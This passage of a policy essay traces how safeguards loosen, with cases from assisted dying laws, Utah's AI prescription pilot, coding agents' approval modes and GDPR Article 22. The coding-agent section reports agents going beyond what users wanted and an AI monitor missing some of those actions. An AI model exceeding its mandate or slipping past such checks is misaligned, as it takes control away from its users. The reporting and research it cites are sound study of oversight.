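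Each description fits some of the changes. Oregon's exemption for people with less than fifteen days to live is almost purely a repair, because these patients already met the criterion but would have died before the waiting period ended. Victoria's third assessment also applied only to people who already qualified, provided their prognosis was correct. Removing it may lead to more mistaken approvals, but it doesn't make a new kind of patient eligible.

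Victoria's twelve-month limit admits new patients. The 2017 law excluded a person with cancer and ten months to live because legislators chose that limit, not because a check was faulty. Campaigners sometimes blur the difference between changing who is eligible and fixing the process. Go Gentle wants a longer time limit in New South Wales partly to give people more time to complete their applications. A slow process is a good reason to speed it up, but a longer limit would also admit people who have no trouble with the process.

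In the United States, most of the changes have lightened the procedure, and the core limit has held for almost three decades. In Australia, the procedure has become lighter and the eligibility criteria have also widened, with jurisdictions copying the wider criteria from their neighbours. Neither country's record yet supports Jones's fear that the reasoning will extend to children and mental illness. All of these laws still require the patient to be an adult with a condition expected to cause death.

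### England and Wales refuse the first step

British MPs cited this record in November 2024, when the House of Commons first debated the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have covered adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live. Jones quotes one MP who dismissed the slippery slope argument because laws based on terminal illness had not expanded, and another who would support the final bill if the outcome looked like Australia's but oppose it if it looked like Belgium's. MPs backed the bill in principle by a majority of 55.

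The bill first required a High Court judge to approve each case after two doctors had done so. Early in 2025, a committee of MPs replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. Supporters said the panel would bring expertise that a judge lacked and spare the courts a heavy workload. Opponents objected that a safeguard that had helped win the first vote was removed before the second. Both versions required prior review, a check completed before the decision takes effect, and it is not obvious which would have caught more mistakes. But the change gave critics an example of a promised check being dropped before the law existed.

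The majority fell to 23 in June 2025, and the bill ran out of time in the unelected House of Lords. A nearly identical bill returned to the Commons in 2026. Supporters hoped to use the Parliament Acts, which can let a bill become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions (ABC News, *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying*, 2026). MPs rejected the new bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026.

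It is hard to say how much fear of later expansion contributed to the bill's defeat. The Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026) mostly reports objections to the bill as written. Opponents feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure and thought the safeguards for disabled people were too weak. The Royal College of Psychiatrists raised doubts about the protection of people with mental illness. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, said that when asked whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right". His objection concerns how well doctors could apply the six-month limit from the first day, not whether Parliament would later move it.

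The vote count is also evidence against a surge of new opposition. In June 2025 MPs had voted 314 to 291 in favour. The bill's supporters then lost 44 votes while its opponents lost five, so the bill was defeated because fewer MPs voted for it, not because more voted against it. Some MPs did switch sides, and some may have been thinking of expansion. By then Victoria had voted to double its limit for most illnesses, so the claim that laws based on terminal illness don't expand was out of date.

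Rejecting a narrow assisted dying law prevents its later widening, but it also denies an assisted death to people who would have qualified and wanted one. Roughly 570,000 people die in England and Wales each year. At Oregon's current rate of 1 per cent, about 5,700 would have an assisted death, although Oregon took nearly three decades to reach that rate and the British service would not have opened before 2031. People who think assisted dying is wrong in itself will count those deaths as a harm avoided, while those who accept the narrow law and fear only what might follow will count them as a benefit to weigh against that risk.

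Refusal may not last either. Lauren Edwards, the MP who brought the bill back, said after the vote that the issue "will be picked up again". A later bill could be narrower or wider than this one. Meanwhile, patients with the money and strength to travel can go to Switzerland for an assisted death.

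## Utah: an AI system that renews prescriptions in supervised stages

Utah's first agreement on AI prescribing lets Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health chatbot, use its system to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors first check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then check every renewal after it does, and finally check only a sample. The agreement set out these reductions in human review in advance, whereas legislators usually wrote assisted dying laws as settled rules and changed them later.

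Because the plan is public, we can distinguish the loosening the parties agreed to at the start from any that came later. Doctronic's system was still in the first stage as of the last public report. But Utah has since let another company's AI write new prescriptions, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do.

### What Utah waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for them agrees. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

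The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), permits the AI system to authorise renewals for Utah residents. The licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or some of its telehealth rules, against this use. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

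A state can't waive federal law, and in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether a later Utah system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. This may stay unresolved for a while, because the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

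The contract lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

A patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, matches the name to the patient, and checks Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from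 an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point and must see a clinician after a certain number of renewals.

### How the stages work

Under the contract as signed, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the fact. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

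At the launch, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug during the first stage, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar account. The signed text contains no such rule, but the state later added one, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now advances separately once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions within it, and the office must still approve the move.

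This change makes the rule stricter. Under the original rule, prior review of blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them took blood pressure pills. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups the state means, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the last group moves to the next stage.

Accounts of the second stage also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases, while the contract requires doctors to review all of them. The state's published list of contract changes doesn't include such a change. If the company plans to sample, doctors would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases, far fewer than Utah agreed to.

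The contract is also vague about what counts as passing a stage. It requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the system, among other things, but sets no minimum. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the state's agreement with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, lists pass marks of above 98 per cent for the first stage and above 99 per cent for the second. The office says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". Without a published pass mark for Doctronic, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a decision to advance had followed the evidence.

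### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations to renew. In the rest they asked for more information, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals.

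Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals and referred the other 28 to a doctor. The first doctor questioned six or seven of the recommended renewals, and about two got no doctor's approval. Reviewers thought about nine of the 28 referrals were too cautious. The system therefore made more referrals that reviewers thought too cautious than recommendations that the first doctor questioned.

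The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The review method also biased the 97 per cent figure upwards. As reported, second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so they could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice.

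*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The 91 per cent agreement rate therefore seems less worrying, since doctors often differ on borderline cases. But if the two companies measure agreement in the same way, neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's first pass mark.

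Before the launch, Doctronic had cited a much higher figure, from a study whose authors included both its founders. In 500 urgent-care video consultations, the system's treatment plan aligned with the doctor's in 99.2 per cent of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. The study didn't test renewals, which depend on whether a long-term treatment still suits the patient. It therefore provided little evidence about the job that Utah gave the system, and the difference between 99 and 91 per cent doesn't show that performance fell.

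The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious incidents as of the last detailed update, about three months in. The company rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients were better off.

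The state has since started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party check the company's data. Outside reviewers could then find out whether Doctronic's doctors were too lenient and whether its reports are complete. The evaluators do not appear to have published any findings yet.

### What has changed since the signing

The table classifies the main changes to Doctronic's terms and to Utah's wider programme.

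| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| Each medication group needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions | Tightening |
| The state removed two drugs from the list | Tightening |
| The state strengthened its requirements on health records and legal liability | Tightening |
| The state started an independent evaluation | Tightening |
| The state and Doctronic postponed the collection of some data | Weaker oversight, meant to be temporary |
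| Legion Health and August AI received permission to renew prescriptions | Mostly growth in use |
| Nolla Health received permission to write new prescriptions for acne | Wider criteria |
| Expect Fitness received permission to design pelvic floor therapy plans | Wider criteria |

The terms for Doctronic itself have mostly tightened, then, while the programme around it has widened.

The postponed data are the exception. In January the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) listed what the pilot was tracking, including whether patients took their medicine more reliably and what the service cost or saved. Three months later, the state and the company had agreed to start with the main safety measures and add economic and health outcomes later. Starting with safety is sensible, but a regulator and the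 company it regulates agreed between themselves to reduce the reporting. If the rest of the data never arrive, Utah will have to judge the pilot without knowing whether it helped patients or saved money.

In May the office considered how much patient information the system should have. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not test results, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares three options. Utah could require access to the patient's health record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline, or change nothing. The office chose the second option. It cited an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and feared that a strict requirement would exclude the people the pilot might help most.

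Part of the office's reasoning resembles Volokh's equal-treatment mechanism. Pharmacists in Utah may already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. A strict rule would hold the AI system to a standard that these professionals don't meet. Exceptions that lawmakers made for human professionals thus became an argument for making one for the AI system. The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist often knows the patient and a full record matters most in long-term illness.

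The same memorandum called for removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the programme. It proposed that patients on blood thinners answer extra questions and see a doctor regularly. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. It also says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

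Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. The state's slides describe the same caution as "good". Tuning the system this way would mean interpreting the existing rule more broadly. It would also make the completed reviews less useful, because they describe how the system behaved before the change.

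Legion and August AI add little that is new in kind. Doctronic's list already included antidepressants, and both newcomers may renew only what a doctor has prescribed. August AI had not started by early October 2026.

Utah took a bigger step with Nolla Health, whose system can diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults from photographs and answers to questions, and choose a cream or gel from an approved set. When the state defended the Doctronic pilot in April, it listed the ban on new prescriptions among the safeguards. By October it had approved Nolla to write them. Doctronic's founders had said at the launch that they also hoped to move into new prescriptions, in low-risk cases such as some antibiotics.

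Nolla's terms are mostly stricter than Doctronic's original ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bans any clause that limits the company's liability for harm its AI causes, and it allows for outside auditors. According to the state's published answers, doctors must also agree with at least 95 per cent of the system's prescriptions before it can advance. Canada's Bill C-7 similarly combined wider eligibility with stricter checks for the new group. But Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, compared with 250 for Doctronic. The lower number is odd because the state says Nolla's task "carries higher clinical responsibility", although an acne cream can do less damage than a blood thinner.

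No other state has copied the agreement yet, as far as public records show. Arizona and Texas have similar programmes for waiving rules, and Wyoming was preparing one in January. Doctronic has held talks in Arizona and Wyoming.

The time limit may also have grown longer. Doctronic's contract runs for twelve months and allows one extension of up to twelve more. In later answers, the state mentioned up to two extensions, which would raise the maximum from two years to three. The first term ended in October 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it renewed the contract. The default is at least cautious, since the permission lapses if the office does nothing, whereas in Canada inaction would have widened the law.

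### The case for widening in stages

The state argues that it can't learn whether a rule is still needed without suspending it somewhere. A small trial produces evidence, and the office can change or end it at any time. The potential benefit is also large. The office cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, and Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas.

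Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, broadly accepts that case. In a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she writes that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She credits the early reviews by doctors and the referral of complex cases, but objects to the company's liability disclaimers and to the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since acted on both objections. She adds that if the pilot is a first step towards wider use of AI in medicine, someone needs to control what follows.

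In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine paperwork, arguing that each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians said it had "significant concerns", and the American College of Physicians asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

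The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal in advance. The May memorandum gave the same reason for not requiring health records, which would have been a permanent safeguard. This was a fair answer to the claim that patients were in danger that month, but it doesn't answer the board's deeper objection, which becomes stronger once advance review ends. If Doctronic advances, the state will need to revisit both decisions, because the plan removes the review used to justify them.

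The state did give the board a larger role. A joint working group now discusses new proposals before the office approves them, so Nolla's application faced a check that Doctronic's had not.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. On that view, moving from one stage to the next matters less than whether the system should have had to pass a proper examination before it started.

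Critics also predicted a slippery slope. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello warned of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI in health care and soon find they have allowed far more than they expected. Nolla's approval fits both forecasts, at least in direction.

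It is harder to establish whether the Doctronic pilot helped cause this. Utah's programme was open to any AI company from the start, so Nolla could have applied anyway. But the first agreement probably made later ones easier to set up, as in Volokh's example of the street cameras. The office had already negotiated a contract, found clinical reviewers and worked out a sequence of stages that it could adapt. At one point, the office had about 40 new proposals waiting.

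The state also approved Nolla before anyone had published results on how a prescribing system performs in Utah without a doctor's prior review. Doctronic needs the office's permission before its system can work without that review, but the office did not wait for the system to go through the later stages before allowing new kinds of prescribing.

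## Coding agents: users who stop approving each action

In Utah, a contract sets out when doctors may stop checking each prescription renewal before it is issued. People who write software with AI agents decide for themselves when to stop approving each action. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and can also use the user's computer to edit files, run commands and fetch material from the internet. Mistakes usually do less harm here than in medicine, because programmers can test code and restore an earlier version. The company behind an agent can record how users respond to its requests for approval, so it can directly measure how far they move away from approving each action.

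### How an agent asks permission

Most of the public data concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent pauses before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical request, to run a test suite. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further requests about commands of that kind, approve it and switch to automatic approval, or refuse. Two of these four answers also remove later checks.

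The main modes, as Anthropic describes them, differ in how much runs without a request.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Who or what checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and a fixed set of read-only commands | The user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands inside the project folder | The user |
| Auto | Most actions, once a second AI model has let them through | Mainly the second model |
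| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

"Automatic approval" can mean that a model checks each action in place of the person, or that nothing does. The procedure is lighter in both cases because the human check is gone. When a user stays in manual mode but clicks yes without reading, the procedure is the same but the oversight is weaker.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran on full automatic approval, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750. Auto mode had not yet launched, so no second model checked actions in the user's place.

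Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The often-quoted figure on long runs is the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users was doubling and people had gone back from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

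Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, approving fewer individual steps but watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, and to ask whether people can intervene.

The interruption figures are weaker support for this than they look. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

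The rise in automatic approval may also reflect a selection effect. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, which needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions by the study's publication in February. The accounts at the far end of the curve therefore belong to very heavy users, who may have liked automatic approval from the start. Following the same accounts over time would show how many people changed their habits.

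Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April, lends more support to the company's view. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. Sessions by people of intermediate skill or above reached verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions. So those who know the task best delegate more and get better results, at least by the ratings of the Claude model that classified the sessions. But a session can succeed at its task and still expose a password.

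### From approval fatigue to automated approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a less flattering account of the same users. It reports that they accept 93 per cent of permission requests and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded with auto mode, which hands the approvals to a second model.

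This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter flags anything doubtful for a slower step that reasons about it. In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully.

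When auto mode launched in March 2026, teams needed an administrator's approval to use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. From 14 August, new sessions on the same plans started in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise, and later versions extended this default to every plan.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97 per cent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

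The main evidence was an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

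The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, although people who get through 50 requests may also be less careful to begin with. Fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Testers also added little protection beyond auto mode, refusing only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Anthropic sells the product, and testers with none of their own work at stake may have been more careless than programmers protecting a real project. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well it resists attack.

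Users had stopped reading the approval requests, and the company used this as a reason to stop sending most of them. A critic who predicted that the human check would weaken and then disappear was right about Claude Code. But the replacement caught over six times as many dangerous commands in the test, so whether users are less protected depends on whether the check was meant to prevent damage or to keep the decision with a person.

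### Why people approve what they should refuse

A permission request often leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

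In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve twelve requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. With a display that restated the user's instruction and linked the request to earlier steps, they approved 24 per cent. A plain log of the same facts brought the figure down to 32.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the added information. With the fuller display, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Twelve decisions are hardly enough to tire anyone, so poor information probably explains more of these errors than habit does.

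Asking users to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

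The standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the model's review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, but when asked, they mostly said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group.

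*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. It suggests that how closely people check an agent's actions also depends on trust, time pressure and the damage an action could do. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. That is a good reason not to offer "don't ask again" at the moment when someone wants the interruption to end.

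### How strong automation bias is

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers first built up trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

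Newer experiments mostly report smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate for wrong advice alone was higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting errors worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer.

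How much effort checking takes seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. The stakes matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none.

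On that evidence, programmers guarding their own projects should do better than Anthropic's paid testers. But the medical results may overstate how well programmers handle permission requests, because assessing a sample is a pathologist's job, while a permission request interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to grow. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only supervise lose practice at the work and with it the ability to spot mistakes. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users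 approve whatever reads smoothly, and training therefore favours plans that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the reader to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Their evidence that users lose skill comes largely from other uses of AI and from users' own reports, so their claim about agents is a plausible forecast rather than a measurement.

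### What would tell the two readings apart

In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that those who granted agents more autonomy were more likely to approve the remaining requests without close review, and no more likely to use other safeguards. If stepping in had replaced step-by-step approval, we would expect these developers to make up for the agents' extra freedom with other precautions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

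The same survey gives Anthropic's reading some support, since 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 65 per cent named a misunderstood task as a reason for intervening, while only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, though they suggest that both readings can be partly true. Experienced users may check whether the agent is building the right thing but pay much less attention to what it might break.

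Approval rates can't distinguish careful review from careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses those ten and another twenty unwanted ones approves 97 per cent. A careless user who refuses thirty at random has the same approval rate but will catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Mitchell and her co-authors propose better signs, such as whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work, whether users disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

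Researchers could test this most clearly by following the same users for months on their own projects and planting errors, some in permission requests and others in the middle of automatically approved runs. Nothing harmful would actually be carried out. If habit explains the shift, users will catch a smaller share of the errors as they gain experience. If the shift is sensible, experienced users on automatic approval will stop a bad run before it does damage at least as often as new users refuse a bad request. Anthropic's experiment tested only requests, in single sessions with hired testers. The case for relying on users to step in depends on how well they interrupt bad runs, and nobody appears to have published the same test for that.

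## Laws on decisions made without a human: data protection and health insurance

A programmer can switch off an agent's approval requests because no law requires them, but the law does require a human to take part in some other decisions. Such limits have recently loosened in data protection and tightened in American health insurance. The United Kingdom loosened its restriction on fully automated decisions in February 2026, and the European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's. More than a dozen US states now have rules on AI in health coverage decisions, most of which stop an algorithm from refusing care by itself.

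### What Article 22 restricts

The European restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally count, while choosing which advertisement to show them usually wouldn't.

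The rule has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human step took a decision outside the rule, an organisation could escape it by paying someone to click "approve". To prevent this, the EU's data protection regulators issued guidelines in 2018 saying that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means that the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. This is hard to verify from outside, because automation bias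 can lead even a qualified reviewer to approve decisions without properly checking them.

The EU Court of Justice broadened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another issued the refusal.

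The wording of Article 22 hadn't changed. Canadian courts had made more patients eligible by interpreting the right to assisted dying broadly, but here a broad interpretation extended a restriction, so fewer decisions could be delegated to machines.

### The UK replaces a ban with a permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 a government task force recommended abolishing it, but most respondents to a public consultation opposed that. Conservative ministers then drafted a compromise, which lapsed with the 2024 election, and the Labour government passed a similar one in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

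The table paraphrases the old rule, its British replacement and the Commission's proposal for the EU.

| | EU rule in force, and UK rule until February 2026 | UK rule now | Commission's proposal, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards | Allowed only on listed grounds |
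| Grounds for using ordinary personal data | Contract, legal authority or explicit consent | No special ground needed in most cases | The same three, but a contract can qualify even if a human could have decided |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or legal authority | Unchanged |
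| The person's safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision | Unchanged |

For most data, the UK has therefore widened the criteria for automated decisions. A lender that wants to automate refusals no longer has to show that automation is necessary or that the customer agreed to it. The Act has replaced this limit on which decisions a machine may make with review after the decision. The customer can still get a human to intervene, but this helps only people who realise that something went wrong and have the energy to complain.

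The Act also puts the test of "meaningful human involvement", which previously appeared only in guidance, into statute. That could have made the rule firmer, but ministers can now specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. If they decided that a brief glance was enough, decisions made that way would no longer be "automated" and the safeguards would not apply. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but Parliament can't amend them and very rarely rejects them. By contrast, ministers can add to the list of safeguards but can't shorten it.

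The standard for the intelligence services is even looser. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it. Taken literally, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an official could have objected but never opened the file.

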